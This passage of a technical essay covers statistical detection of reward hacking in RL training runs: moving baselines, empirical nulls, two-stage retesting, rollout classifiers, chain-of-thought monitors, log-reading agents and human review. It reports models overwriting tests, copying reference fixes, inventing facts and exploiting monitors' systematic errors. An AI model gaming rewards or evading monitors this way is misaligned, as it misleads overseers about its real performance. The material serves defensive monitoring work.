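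A developer can use the mixture to get an error guarantee that does not depend on its assumptions about exploits. The likelihood ratio $f_1(y)/f_0(y)$ is an e-value if $f_0$ describes the healthy environments correctly. For the observed jump of 0.30, the ratio is about 27. With e-values, keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% in a single check of 400 environments requires a ratio of $400/0.05 = 8{,}000$. Reaching a 95% probability of an exploit from a 1% share requires about 1,900. By either standard, 50 steps of data give far too little evidence to act as if the exploit were certain, but the developer can still use the 21% probability to choose which environment to examine next.

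## When the baseline moves: learning, changing difficulty and shared weights

The calculations so far assume that each environment's pass rate stays constant when nothing is wrong. In a working run, however, training raises pass rates. The null hypothesis used for every p-value and likelihood ratio should therefore be that the pass rate is rising at an ordinary pace.

### Ordinary learning as the null hypothesis

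In the LegoEnv run, Jiang and colleagues saw the average training reward rise over 252 steps from 0.40 to 0.52 in 316 environments they had repaired, and from 0.48 to 0.56 in 980 that needed no repair. If the healthy environments of the invented run learned as fast as the repaired ones, each would gain about 0.024 per 50-step window. A developer who was still using 0.40 as the baseline at step 252 would then get about three false alarms per window, instead of 0.05, with the Bonferroni threshold for 400 reward curves.

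A moving baseline affects sequential detectors sooner because the error compounds. With independent rollouts, the average likelihood ratio per rollout rises from 1 at a healthy rate of 0.40 to 1.025 at 0.42, and the expected product over a window of 128 rollouts grows to about 24. After about 320 steps of learning at this pace, the healthy rate passes 0.55 and the CUSUM drifts upward even when nothing is wrong, so it will eventually raise a false alarm.

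Updating the healthy rate fixes this, but as the model learns, an exploit can raise the pass rate by less, so it takes longer to detect. For an exploit in half of the rollouts, the detection delay grows from 142 steps at an honest pass rate of 0.40 to about 214 steps at 0.52 and 710 steps at 0.80, where the exploit can add only 0.10 to the pass rate.

The environment's own history is the obvious source for the healthy rate. The table compares several baselines for a new 50-step window, assuming a correlation of 0.3 within groups and steady learning at 0.024 per window.

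| Baseline | Exploit's jump, in standard errors | Apparent jump from ordinary learning, in standard errors | False alarms per window among 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 200 steps | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average of the last 500 steps | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Line fitted to the last 200 steps | 1.9 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Line fitted to the last 500 steps | 2.4 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average of the last 200 steps, plus the run's average slope | 2.6 | 0 | 0.05 |

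An average lags behind a rising curve, and a longer average lags more. A fitted line doesn't lag, but it forecasts poorly when the data are this thin. Its slope over 200 steps has a standard error of 0.045 per window, nearly twice the true slope. The last row combines the environment's own level with a slope estimated from all 400 environments, which is a form of shrinkage. This works well for environments that learn at roughly the average pace.

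A misjudged trend can also hide an exploit. Suppose that an exploit spreads steadily over 200 steps, lifting the pass rate from 0.40 to 0.70, and then stops growing. A line fitted to those 200 steps predicts about 0.74 for the next window, so the actual rate of 0.70 looks slightly low. If the developer instead fits a line once and never updates it, the line keeps climbing after honest learning stops, and ten windows later it is 0.23 too high. An exploit that adds 0.30 to the pass rate would then lift the rate only 0.07 above the line.

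Similar environments can serve as a baseline if they don't share the exploit. Using the average of 19 of them adds less than 3% to the standard error of a comparison. But similar environments often share flaws. According to *Maco-RL* (2026), models in two of its coding environments learned to obtain rewards from reference implementations that they could access, mostly by retrieving the fix from the project's Git history or copying the target code from another directory. A developer who compared these two environments could have mistaken the shared exploit for real progress in both.

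Earlier runs avoid that problem if someone has checked them for exploits. Their curves are useful only if the model, the graders and the mix have changed little. Even then, step numbers may not correspond. A run with a higher learning rate may reach in 100 steps what the earlier run reached in 200, so matching the runs by average pass rate is safer than matching them by step.

### Shocks that move many curves together

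Because the environments share weights, and usually the software that generates rollouts, a change in the learning rate or a fault in that software can move hundreds of curves at once. If the common movement in window $t$ is $c_t$ and environment $j$ responds to it with strength $\lambda_j$, the observed pass rate is

$$y_{jt} = \mu_{jt} + \lambda_j c_t + \varepsilon_{jt},$$

where $\mu_{jt}$ is the rate expected from ordinary learning and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is sampling noise.

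In the invented run, a shock that raised every pass rate by 0.10 would produce about 1.8 false alarms in a window. A drop of 0.10 would cancel a third of the exploit's jump. To remove the shared part of the shock, we can calculate how far the run's average pass rate is from its expected value and subtract that difference from each environment's pass rate. This adds almost no noise because the average covers 400 environments. It leaves $(\lambda_j-\bar\lambda)\,c_t$, so the correction is complete only if every environment responds equally to the shock.

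A shared change probably doesn't affect every environment equally. Jiang and colleagues found that a setting in their evaluation software had been dropping a model's earlier reasoning between tool calls. Restoring that reasoning raised the benchmark scores of two untrained models by 5.3 and 6.5 points, but those of two smaller models by only 0.5 and 1.8. These are differences between models on one benchmark, not between environments in one run, though the same fault could plausibly hurt long tasks more than short ones. If the strengths $\lambda_j$ in the invented run had a standard deviation of 0.5 around an average of 1, subtracting the average would reduce the 1.8 false alarms to about 0.25.

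Estimating each $\lambda_j$ by regressing the environment's past departures on the run's is likely to make matters worse with so few rollouts. Over 20 windows in which the common movement had a standard deviation of 0.02, each estimate would have a standard error of about 1.1, which is larger than $\lambda_j$ itself. Assuming that every $\lambda_j$ equals 1 is better, unless the shocks are large or the developer estimates one value for a whole family of environments.

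A more serious weakness of subtraction is that an exploit that spreads widely also moves the metrics of many environments together, so the correction removes its effect along with the shocks.

| Exploited environments out of 400 | Rise in the run average | Exploited environment's excess over the average | Its excess over the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
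| 100 | 0.075 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.150 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |

When a monitor subtracts the movement common to all environments and half of them are exploited, the healthy half appear to fall by as much as the exploited half appear to rise. Using the median instead of the average tolerates slightly more exploited environments before failing in the same way. The monitor must therefore plot the common movement as well. A rise of 0.15 in the run average is about 29 standard errors over 50 steps, so it would be clearly visible, although the curve cannot show whether the cause was an exploit, a software change or a week of good learning progress.

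### Efron's empirical null

Common shocks shift the centre of the z-scores, and other easily made mistakes change their spread. For example, if the correlation within groups were 0.5 instead of the assumed 0.3, the z-scores of healthy environments would have a standard deviation of 1.24 instead of 1. With a common rise of 0.03 as well, the threshold of 3.66 would produce about 1.4 false alarms per window instead of 0.05.

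An analyst who runs hundreds of tests can use the results to see what "nothing wrong" looks like, rather than having to trust the theory as with a single test. Efron (2004), in *Choosing a Null Hypothesis in Large-Scale Tests*, illustrated this with 444 z-scores from a study of drug mutations. Theory predicts that unaffected cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the curve fitted to the histogram's central peak had a mean of about −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. Efron called this fitted curve the empirical null and proposed testing each case against it.

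*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) sets out the method. It assumes that most z-scores near zero come from unaffected cases, fits a bell curve to the histogram counts there, and uses the fitted mean $\delta_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ to rescale every score:

$$z_j' = \frac{z_j-\delta_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

For the miscalibrated run just described, $\delta_0$ would be about 0.30 and $\sigma_0$ about 1.24. The exploited environment's expected score would fall from 3.25 to 2.4, but no real evidence would be lost.

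The correction can also lower the threshold. In gene-activity data from an HIV study, *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) found a central peak with a standard deviation of only 0.75. A run would show a similarly narrow peak if the developer had assumed too much correlation within groups. The usual threshold of 3.66 would then be too strict, because a raw score of 2.75 would be as convincing as 3.66 normally is.

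According to the 2007 paper, the method needs at least hundreds of cases (here, environments), which need not be independent. A simple estimate of $\sigma_0$ from the middle half of the scores has a standard error of about 6% with 400 environments and about 25% with 21. Even small errors matter in the tails, as *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns. A score of 3.66 has a p-value of 0.00013 if the true standard deviation is 1 and less than half that if it is 0.95. Estimation also makes the tests dependent, because every p-value relies on the same two fitted numbers. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) cautions that this dependence may undermine the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee.

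Like subtraction, the empirical null fails when exploits are widespread, and it fails somewhat sooner as they spread. If the policy exploited 80 of the 400 environments, estimating the null from the median and the middle half of the scores would give a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The score of a typical exploited environment would then drop from 2.95 to about 1.9, well inside the normal range of the fitted curve. Fitting a narrower part of the peak should reduce this distortion but relies on fewer environments.

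A better protection is to estimate the null from environments known to be clean. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) does this for protein measurements, using cases known to be unaffected as negative controls. It compared several ways of fitting the null, and only the two that used the controls gave p-values whose bulk was nearly uniform, as it should be when most cases are unaffected. In a training run, the controls could be environments whose graders someone has audited thoroughly. Comparing every other environment with the average of 20 controls would raise the standard error by about 2.5%, and an exploit would still appear at its full size even if it had reached half of the environments. Twenty controls are enough to estimate a shift common to all environments, but not how much the environments vary around it. The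 controls also have to resemble the other environments. If the easiest graders to audit belong to the simplest tasks, the model may learn the controls at a different pace.

### Adaptive difficulty and flat reward curves

In some runs the tasks change along with the policy. Zeng and colleagues start each environment at difficulty level 0. Once the policy has made at least 128 attempts at the hardest current level, the software checks its accuracy there and adds a harder level if it is 90% or more. New problems come from at most the four hardest levels, so the easiest one eventually drops out.

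An environment's pass rate is then a poor measure of progress. It rises as the policy masters the top level, falls when a harder one is added, and may end the run where it began. The difficulty level is a better measure because it rises as the policy improves.

An exploit is also harder to see on the reward curve. Suppose the policy passes 95% of problems on an environment's three easier levels and 40% on the hardest, for an overall pass rate of 0.81. If an exploit now makes every attempt at the hardest level pass, the overall rate rises only to 0.96. The increase is 0.60 on the hardest level but 0.15 overall, because three quarters of the problems come from the easier levels. The difficulty then starts to rise. Without an exploit, the policy would eventually meet problems it could not solve, but if the exploit works at every difficulty, the difficulty keeps rising.

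The level reacts slowly, however. In the invented run, an environment with four active levels gets 0.64 rollouts per step at the top level, so collecting 128 rollouts takes about 200 steps. Even a policy that passed everything could reach only level 6 in 1,000 steps. An environment can also be promoted by luck. If the true accuracy at the top level is 80%, roughly one check in nine would show 90% or more, and the rule never lowers the level afterward. A single promotion is therefore weak evidence, and a long series of promotions at close to the maximum speed is a better sign for a developer to look for.

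Levels are not comparable between environments either. In a joint run on 256 environments, Zeng and colleagues found that the highest levels at step 400 ranged from 0 to 12. Each environment defines its own scale, so one more level makes a list to be sorted about 10% longer but adds one vertex to a graph puzzle. It makes sense to compare an environment's pace only with its own earlier pace.

A quicker measure adjusts the pass rate for difficulty. Suppose that the log-odds of passing depend on the policy's ability $a$ and the level $d$:

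$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,d.$$

If each level lowers the log-odds by $b=0.5$, and the pass rate in an environment is 40% at level 5 and later 40% at level 8, ability $a$ has risen by 1.5, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 75% at the same level. The developer can monitor $a$ like any other metric, using every rollout and not only those at the top level. If the estimate of $b$ falls to zero, the pass rate no longer depends on difficulty, which deserves attention because honest attempts should fail more often on harder problems.

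Other adjustment rules could hide an exploit completely. For example, software might keep raising the difficulty until the pass rate returns to 0.40. An exploit in one rollout out of six would briefly lift the rate to 0.50. The software would then make the problems harder until honest attempts passed only 28% of the time, and the curve would again be flat at 0.40.

Fixing the difficulty doesn't solve this problem. When Zeng and colleagues trained on one environment with a low, fixed difficulty range, the policy mastered it, and eventually all the rewards within each group were the same. If honest attempts already pass 98% of the time, an exploit can raise the pass rate by at most two percentage points.

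### New skills and exploits on the same curve

Even a perfectly estimated trend shows only that scores in an environment are rising unusually fast. They jump the same way whether the policy has just discovered how to solve a class of problems or how to fool the grader.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an exact condition for when the two diverge. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that the grader accepts and $q$ the share of accepted rollouts that are hacked. The share of rollouts that are truly correct is $p(1-q)$. Its rate of change is $(1-q)\dot p - p\dot q$, where dots mark rates of change over time, so correctness falls while reward rises whenever

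$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p > 0.$$

The reward curve shows $p$ and $\dot p$ but not $q$. In the invented run, the pass rate of 0.70 after the exploit consists of 0.50 from exploiting rollouts and 0.20 from honest ones, so true correctness has halved from 0.40. If the policy had learned a real skill instead, correctness would be 0.70. In the paper's simulations of a simplified learning problem, the grader accepted two thirds of responses at the start of every run. Two conditions also started with the same hacked share, but in one, correctness soon fell as reward rose, while in the other, reward and correctness both rose throughout the plotted range.

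LegoEnv shows how hard it is to tell why training reward rises in a real run. The pass rate on its separate benchmark flattened at step 40 while training reward kept rising. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the policy continuing to fit the training environments. That is plausible, but the reward curve would look the same if the policy had begun to exploit some of the graders. They checked that reference solutions earn the reward and that doing nothing does not, but these checks would catch only the crudest flaws.

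The flat benchmark curve could also hide a slow gain of a point or two, because one evaluation on 600 tasks has a standard error of about two points and the scores from step 40 onward stayed within a three-point band. A gap between the two curves can therefore have several causes, and a benchmark for the whole run cannot be used to identify which environments produced it. None of this is evidence of hacking in LegoEnv.

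Some sudden progress in the same run may have been legitimate. The starting model had failed all eight of its earlier attempts in 220 of the run's environments. The policy solved 48 of these at least once during training, with the first success at a median of step 91. Some of these successes were probably luck, because a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails eight times in a row about two thirds of the time. Others may reflect new skills, which a monitor would wrongly flag if it treated every first success as suspicious.

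### KL to the reference policy and entropy as warning signs

KL to the reference policy can separate some of these cases. If the pass rate rises from 0.40 under the reference policy to 0.70, the KL must be at least 0.18 nats per rollout, because the KL between two policies is at least as large as the KL between their pass rates. This minimum equals the information per rollout. A policy that only uses its existing successful methods more often can stay close to it. An exploit that grows from 1% of rollouts to 50% adds 1.61 nats. A reward jump with a large rise in KL to the reference policy therefore suggests that the policy is doing something it rarely did before.

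A rise in KL divergence doesn't show that the new behaviour is illegitimate. An honest method that grew from 1% to 50% of rollouts would add the same 1.61 nats and change entropy by the same amount. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues criticise KL for combining all changes into one number and ignoring their direction. They add that severe over-optimisation of a reward model occurs even under strict KL limits, and that an exploit based on a small change of style may barely change the run-wide figure. Their overview lists KL as a detector of large-scale collapse. Splitting KL by environment addresses the dilution of changes in the run-wide figure, but it still doesn't show their direction.

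Falling entropy is a common sign of trouble and accompanies some failures, but it is not an independent warning when the reward itself favors low entropy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on rewards computed from the model's own confidence instead of a grader's verdict. In the worst of its runs that rewarded low entropy per token, accuracy on a coding benchmark peaked at 15.8% at step 20 and ended at 8.3%. By then the model was writing degenerate answers of about 8,000 tokens with almost no entropy. When a penalty on KL to the reference policy was added, the model collapsed to very short answers instead, and the final accuracy did not improve.

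Entropy also falls when there is nothing to exploit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that entropy declined in three small models from different families trained on random rewards. The cause is clipping, which limits how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability. The lower limit increases entropy and the upper limit decreases it, so changing either limit can shift entropy in all environments together. Comparing each environment's entropy with the run average should remove much of this effect, which makes the per-environment curves more useful than the run-wide one.

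What remains is still ambiguous, because a policy can be very predictable whether it has mastered a task or settled on an exploit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that low entropy means a model assigns high probability to its own continuations, not that they are right.

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions one in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward rises and test results fall, the book's troubleshooting guide starts with the reward's components and an audit of the model's behaviour. It lists collapsing entropy as a separate symptom with its own checks.

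## Checking a suspicious environment: extra rollouts, better signals and human review

A sudden rise in one environment's pass rate may reflect chance, a new skill or an exploit. More rollouts can rule out chance, but distinguishing a new skill from an exploit requires a signal other than reward, or a person who reads the rollouts. These checks take compute or time, so a team needs a rule for deciding which environments to check.

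### Two-stage testing with fresh rollouts

In two-stage monitoring, the developer selects environments using a loose threshold on the training data, then collects new data from those environments to check whether the change is real. Suppose the developer of the invented run selects every environment whose pass rate over 50 steps is more than two standard errors above normal. This threshold catches the exploited environment 83% of the time, compared with 22% for the Bonferroni threshold, but it also selects about nine healthy environments per window.

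For each selected environment, the developer then collects one rollout on each of 128 new prompts, or an eighth of the 1,024 rollouts in one step. Because each rollout comes from a different prompt, the results are independent and the standard error is 0.043. The exploit's expected z is 6.9, compared with 3.0 in the training data, where the same number of rollouts came from only eight prompts.

This second test has enough statistical power to keep the Bonferroni threshold of 3.66. The exploited environment would exceed it more than 99.9% of the time, while the nine healthy ones would together produce about 0.001 false alarms per window. If one window in 100 contains an exploit, the two stages together raise an average of 0.83 true alarms and 0.11 false alarms per 100 windows. The Bonferroni threshold alone gave 0.22 true alarms per 100 windows, and up to five of those windows had false alarms.

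The extra rollouts equal about 2.5% of those in the window and need no weight update. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that in the reinforcement learning of a trillion-parameter model, generating rollouts took 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights 43.5% and grading 12.7%. In a run like that, a test rollout would cost a little over half as much as a training rollout. Xiaomi's steps are also much larger, with 1,568 prompts each. With 400 equally sampled environments, each environment would get eight prompts in about two steps instead of 50.

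The second test must use only data collected after the selection. A healthy environment is selected only when luck has raised its observed pass rate, on average to 0.64 in this example. If the developer waited another 50 steps and tested all 100 steps together, the lucky first half would still raise the average. About half of the selected healthy environments would then reach significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level, compared with 5% if the test used only the new data.

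The prompts must be new as well. Most of the noise in the original result came from the choice of prompts, so if the developer reran the same eight, a selected healthy environment would again show a pass rate of about 0.61 on average.

Getting a z of 6.9 also requires the developer to know the environment's normal pass rate. The developer can estimate it by running an older checkpoint on the same 128 prompts. This doubles the number of rollouts and adds the older checkpoint's noise, which lowers the z to about 5.9. If the two checkpoints were run on different prompts, the z would be 4.9. The older checkpoint must predate the exploit but shouldn't be much older. At the learning pace assumed earlier, 0.024 per 50 steps, a policy with no exploit would beat its checkpoint from 200 steps ago by 0.096, or 1.9 standard errors.

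Environments that generate problems by program can supply as many new prompts as the developer wants, but some others can't supply 128. An environment with only 32 unused prompts would need four rollouts on each, giving an effective sample size of 67 and a z of about 5.0, which is still enough. The developer should keep all these rollouts out of training so that the test doesn't reinforce the exploit. With only one rollout per prompt, GRPO would get no training signal anyway.

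### Choosing where to sample

This scheme gives every selected environment the same number of extra rollouts. Methods for change detection under sampling limits adjust the number as results come in. Halme and Koivunen review a setting in which a monitor can observe only $L$ of $K$ streams at each step and uses past data to choose them. For $L = 1$, they describe the scanning rule mentioned earlier, which stays with a stream until its CUSUM returns to zero or raises an alarm.

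Suppose the developer reserves 5% of the invented run's budget for this rule, which is 51 single-prompt rollouts per step, and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 steps. The CUSUM leaves a healthy environment after about 2.6 rollouts, so one pass through all 400 environments takes about 20 steps. On 62% of visits to the exploited environment, it leaves too early, often because the first rollout there fails. On average, the rule takes about 45 steps to find the exploit and raise an alarm, compared with about 460 steps if the same 51 rollouts were spread evenly over the environments.

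Scanning is therefore about ten times faster here, though much slower than its theoretical optimality might suggest. The first-order formula gives a delay of little more than one step because it counts only the roughly 59 rollouts needed in the exploited environment. This approximation is accurate when false alarms are so rare that gathering the final evidence takes longer than the search. With 400 environments, the search takes nearly all the time, so it helps to start with those that already look suspicious in the training data.

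A monitor that can observe several streams at once could always choose those with the highest detection statistics, but Halme and Koivunen warn that it may then stay with the same few streams for a long time. One remedy adds a small constant to the statistic of every unobserved stream at each step, so that the monitor eventually observes those streams too. Small positive constants work better than zero in experiments, but nobody has a simple way to find the best value. Another approach, Thompson sampling, chooses streams at random according to the current probability that each has changed.

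The monitor may also be able to choose what to observe. In controlled sensing, it estimates the change from recent data, picks the action that would give the most information if the estimate were right, and occasionally picks one at random. A developer could use this method to choose how hard the test prompts should be. Suppose that honest attempts pass only 10% of an environment's hardest prompts, and that the exploit works on those too. If half of the rollouts use the exploit, the pass rate on those prompts rises from 0.10 to 0.55, and each rollout gives 0.63 nats of information. A rollout on the ordinary mix of prompts gives 0.184 nats, so the developer would need less than a third as many rollouts with the hardest prompts.

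### Signals that carry more information than reward

A classifier that reads rollouts and flags likely exploits can provide much stronger evidence than reward. Suppose it flags 0.5% of healthy rollouts, and that the share rises to 30% in the exploited environment. The information per rollout is

$$0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.005}+0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.995}\approx0.98\text{ nats},$$

more than five times as much as reward provides. With 400 environments and a design effect of 5.5, the detection delay falls from 142 steps to about 27.

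The difference exists because healthy rollouts often pass but rarely trigger the classifier. A pass is 1.75 times as likely after the exploit as before, while a flag is 60 times as likely. The classifier's advantage is even greater early on, when the exploit is in only 5% of rollouts and the classifier provides about 20 times as much information as reward.

Such a classifier doesn't have to be very good. In the invented run, half of the rollouts use the exploit, so a flagged share of 30% means the classifier catches only about 60% of those. False flags matter more than missed exploits, as the table shows.

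| Exploiting rollouts caught | Healthy rollouts flagged | Share flagged after the exploit | Information per rollout (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5% | 30% | 0.98 |
| 60% | 5% | 33% | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 5% | 13% | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.001 |

The fourth classifier is worse than reward alone, and the last one misses this exploit. The developer should therefore keep watching the reward curve even when a classifier raises few or no flags. False flags may also be common in some environments, such as those where the task involves editing tests, so the developer should compare each environment's flag rate with its own earlier rate.

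Splitting by environment helps with this signal too. Across the whole invented run, the exploit would raise the number of flags from 5.1 to 5.9 per step, which is hard to notice. In the exploited environment, flags would rise from one every 78 steps to about three every four steps.

A classifier can detect reward hacking better if it reads the policy's chain of thought, the reasoning the policy writes before acting. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a language model monitor with this access can be far more effective than one that sees only actions and outputs. The monitor can also be weaker than the policy, as in the paper's experiments, where GPT-4o monitored o3-mini.

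Developers can plant exploits in an environment and run the classifier on rollouts that use them to see how many it misses. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds known weaknesses into terminal tasks, so that software can record with certainty when an agent uses one. In an earlier version of the idea, the weakness was a hidden file containing the solution, and reading it counted as a hack. Testing on planted exploits would not show how many unplanned ones the classifier misses, since those may look quite different.

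### Monitor errors that training can exploit

A classifier's accuracy before RL training poorly predicts its accuracy later. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems where it could overwrite the tests. They penalised rollouts that a monitor flagged and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The monitor was either a language model judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations. In most runs, the model still learned to hack.

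Simulated monitors that gave the wrong answer at random 10% or 30% of the time did as well as the real monitors or better, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. A policy can't exploit random errors, but it can find a pattern in a real monitor's errors and keep hacking without being penalised. In runs with the judge, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and such explanations made the judge slightly less accurate.

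A monitor's random errors weaken its signal but average out over many rollouts. In the invented run, a monitor that is randomly wrong 10% of the time would provide 0.51 nats per rollout, and one that is wrong 30% of the time would provide 0.09, about half as much as the reward does. But if the errors are systematic, collecting more rollouts would only repeat them.

A second judge is not an independent check either. When the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%, although the policy had never trained against them. All the judges had performed similarly on the validation data before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. In another environment, where the policy wrote biographies and could score higher by inventing facts, a probe caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of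 the hacks that emerged.

Wong and colleagues recommend setting monitors to catch as many hacks as possible and accepting a high false-positive rate. Their advice concerns penalties during training, where monitors that rarely fired failed to suppress hacking. It also suits the first stage of a two-stage monitor, because fresh data can remove false alarms but cannot recover an environment that the first stage missed. But false flags can make a signal almost useless for tracking an environment's rate, as the table of classifiers showed.

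A classifier used only for monitoring puts no direct pressure on the policy to evade it. Once its flags reduce the reward, the remaining exploits are mainly those it misses, so a falling flag rate may mean either less hacking or better-hidden hacking. A team that penalises hacks should therefore keep at least one signal out of the reward. The results from Wong and colleagues suggest that this signal should differ from the training judge in more than the choice of model. Those results come from one small policy trained without a chain of thought, so larger models may behave differently.

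### An agent that reads training logs

A classifier that looks at one rollout at a time can miss a change of style that is obvious when early and late rollouts are compared side by side. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent to make this comparison for their CHERRL runs. The agent is a language model with tools to open the log at any step, count patterns, run Python code and record hypotheses. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus that reveals the planted flaw. It typically compares the beginning and end of the run, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at several steps and narrows down when it began.

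The agent was tested on the six CHERRL runs in which hacking occurred. The main alternatives were Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, and a fixed monitor that read three rollouts at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. For each method, the table gives the total error over the runs in which that method detected hacking. The last column averages four of the six runs.

| Method | Distance from the reference onset (steps) | Distance from the range of plausible onsets (steps) | Runs missed | Cost per run |
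|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 120 | 11 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 | $0.46 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 | $0.003 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees scores | 300 | 255 | 3 | $0.003 |

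The detection agent was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where hacking grew so slowly that plausible onsets span 142 steps. The method in the second row uses the same language model, so the agent's search procedure probably accounts for much of its advantage. The agent was also fairly consistent, with a standard deviation of roughly 8 steps across repeated trials, compared with more than 160 for the fixed monitor.

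With a small budget of tool calls, the agent often dated the onset far too late. In one development run with a different model, it looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and reported an onset at step 631, when the reference was step 116. The agent can also get the date right but the explanation wrong. A version with another model dated the onset in one self-praise run to within one step but described the shortcut as a format template, which could send a developer to the wrong part of the grader.

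These results don't show how the agent would perform as an alarm. It read complete logs after training had ended, so its 20-step error is not a detection delay. All six runs contained an exploit, so the test cannot give a false-alarm rate, which is the number a team with 400 environments needs most. At the reported price, running the agent on all 400 would cost about $18. If it wrongly reported an exploit in 5% of healthy environments, someone would also have to investigate 20 false reports after each sweep.

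### Human review and its backlog

In the mixture model, an environment with an observed jump of 0.30 had a 21% chance of an exploit. Checking every environment with that probability would take about five checks per exploit found. Without fresh data, the loose threshold would take about 1,100 checks per exploit if one window in 100 contains an exploit. The automatic test should therefore come before human review.

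A reviewer can save time by reading only rollouts that passed. In the invented run, 71% of these use the exploit, so three passing rollouts from different prompts have a 98% chance of including at least one example. If the reviewer recognises only half of the examples, they need to read seven passing rollouts for a 95% chance of spotting the exploit.

A reviewer may find a flaw in the grader that the policy has never used, so confirming an alarm requires an example from the policy's own rollouts. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three frontier models were explicitly told to look for hacks in 1,860 terminal tasks. A language-model judge, with human auditing, identified successful hacks in 22% of the tasks. If a training mix were similar, a reviewer who searched hard enough would find a flaw in about one in five environments,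 whether or not the environment's curve had moved. Such a flaw is still worth fixing, even if the alarm was false.

Human review falls behind when flags arrive faster than people can check them. If the invented run raises ten flags per window and the team can check four, 120 will be waiting after 1,000 steps. A new flag at the back of the queue would wait 1,500 steps, far longer than the detection delay. Checking the most suspicious environments first avoids this wait for strong signals, but weak ones may never be reviewed.

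Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes such a backlog. The company's monitoring had grown from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and review process, and required every fixed environment to pass review again.

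During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The defects included broken tasks and misconfiguration as well as reward hacks, so the figure doesn't measure exploits alone. Still, assuming that one environment in 400 is bad may be very optimistic, at least if the team counts every kind of defect.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, leaving flawed environments in training for longer. It does not say how often this happened. Such mistakes are understandable when most flags are false. If a flag has a 21% chance of indicating a real exploit, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right about four times in five. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. A team could also require a test on fresh data before dismissing a flag, and keep the detector's accumulated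 evidence after a dismissal so that a continuing exploit soon triggers another alarm.

In February, the company had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. It was also writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently because it had learned the habit in environments that did. A curve for one environment would therefore have shown only part of that problem.

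Other laboratories report similar checks. Before training, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each coding task four times, and a second agent judged each solution and compared its verdict with the reward. Four attempts will usually include an exploit that appears in half of rollouts, but they have only a 2% chance of including one that appears in 0.5%. Xiaomi also had an agent search for hacks, and repaired the environments until the agent could find no more. It still audited rollouts regularly during training because the policy might discover new hacks.

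The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes searching within groups for nearly identical code patches that had received different grades. Such a mismatch points to an unreliable grader, even if nobody knows the exploit. The developers also had a model examine every passing submission and gave confirmed hacks zero reward. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports training on 147 environments and lists several kinds of hack, including leaked reference answers, lookup tables and constant answers.

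Confirming a hack takes judgement, and some developers handle uncertain cases separately. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a process that combines fixed rules with language-model judgements, removes confirmed hacks from training and can send suspicious cases for further review. In *Occamy-1.0* (2026), every suspicious rollout gets an independent second review. The developers confirm a hack only if they can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and they send cases with missing evidence to human reviewers. This strict standard protects legitimate rollouts from removal, but the count of confirmed hacks will understate the total.

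Defects can also affect the signals that monitors rely on. Anthropic discovered that in a fraction of its runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI made a similar mistake in some training of recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI argued that the accident had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

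### Setting the alarm threshold from costs

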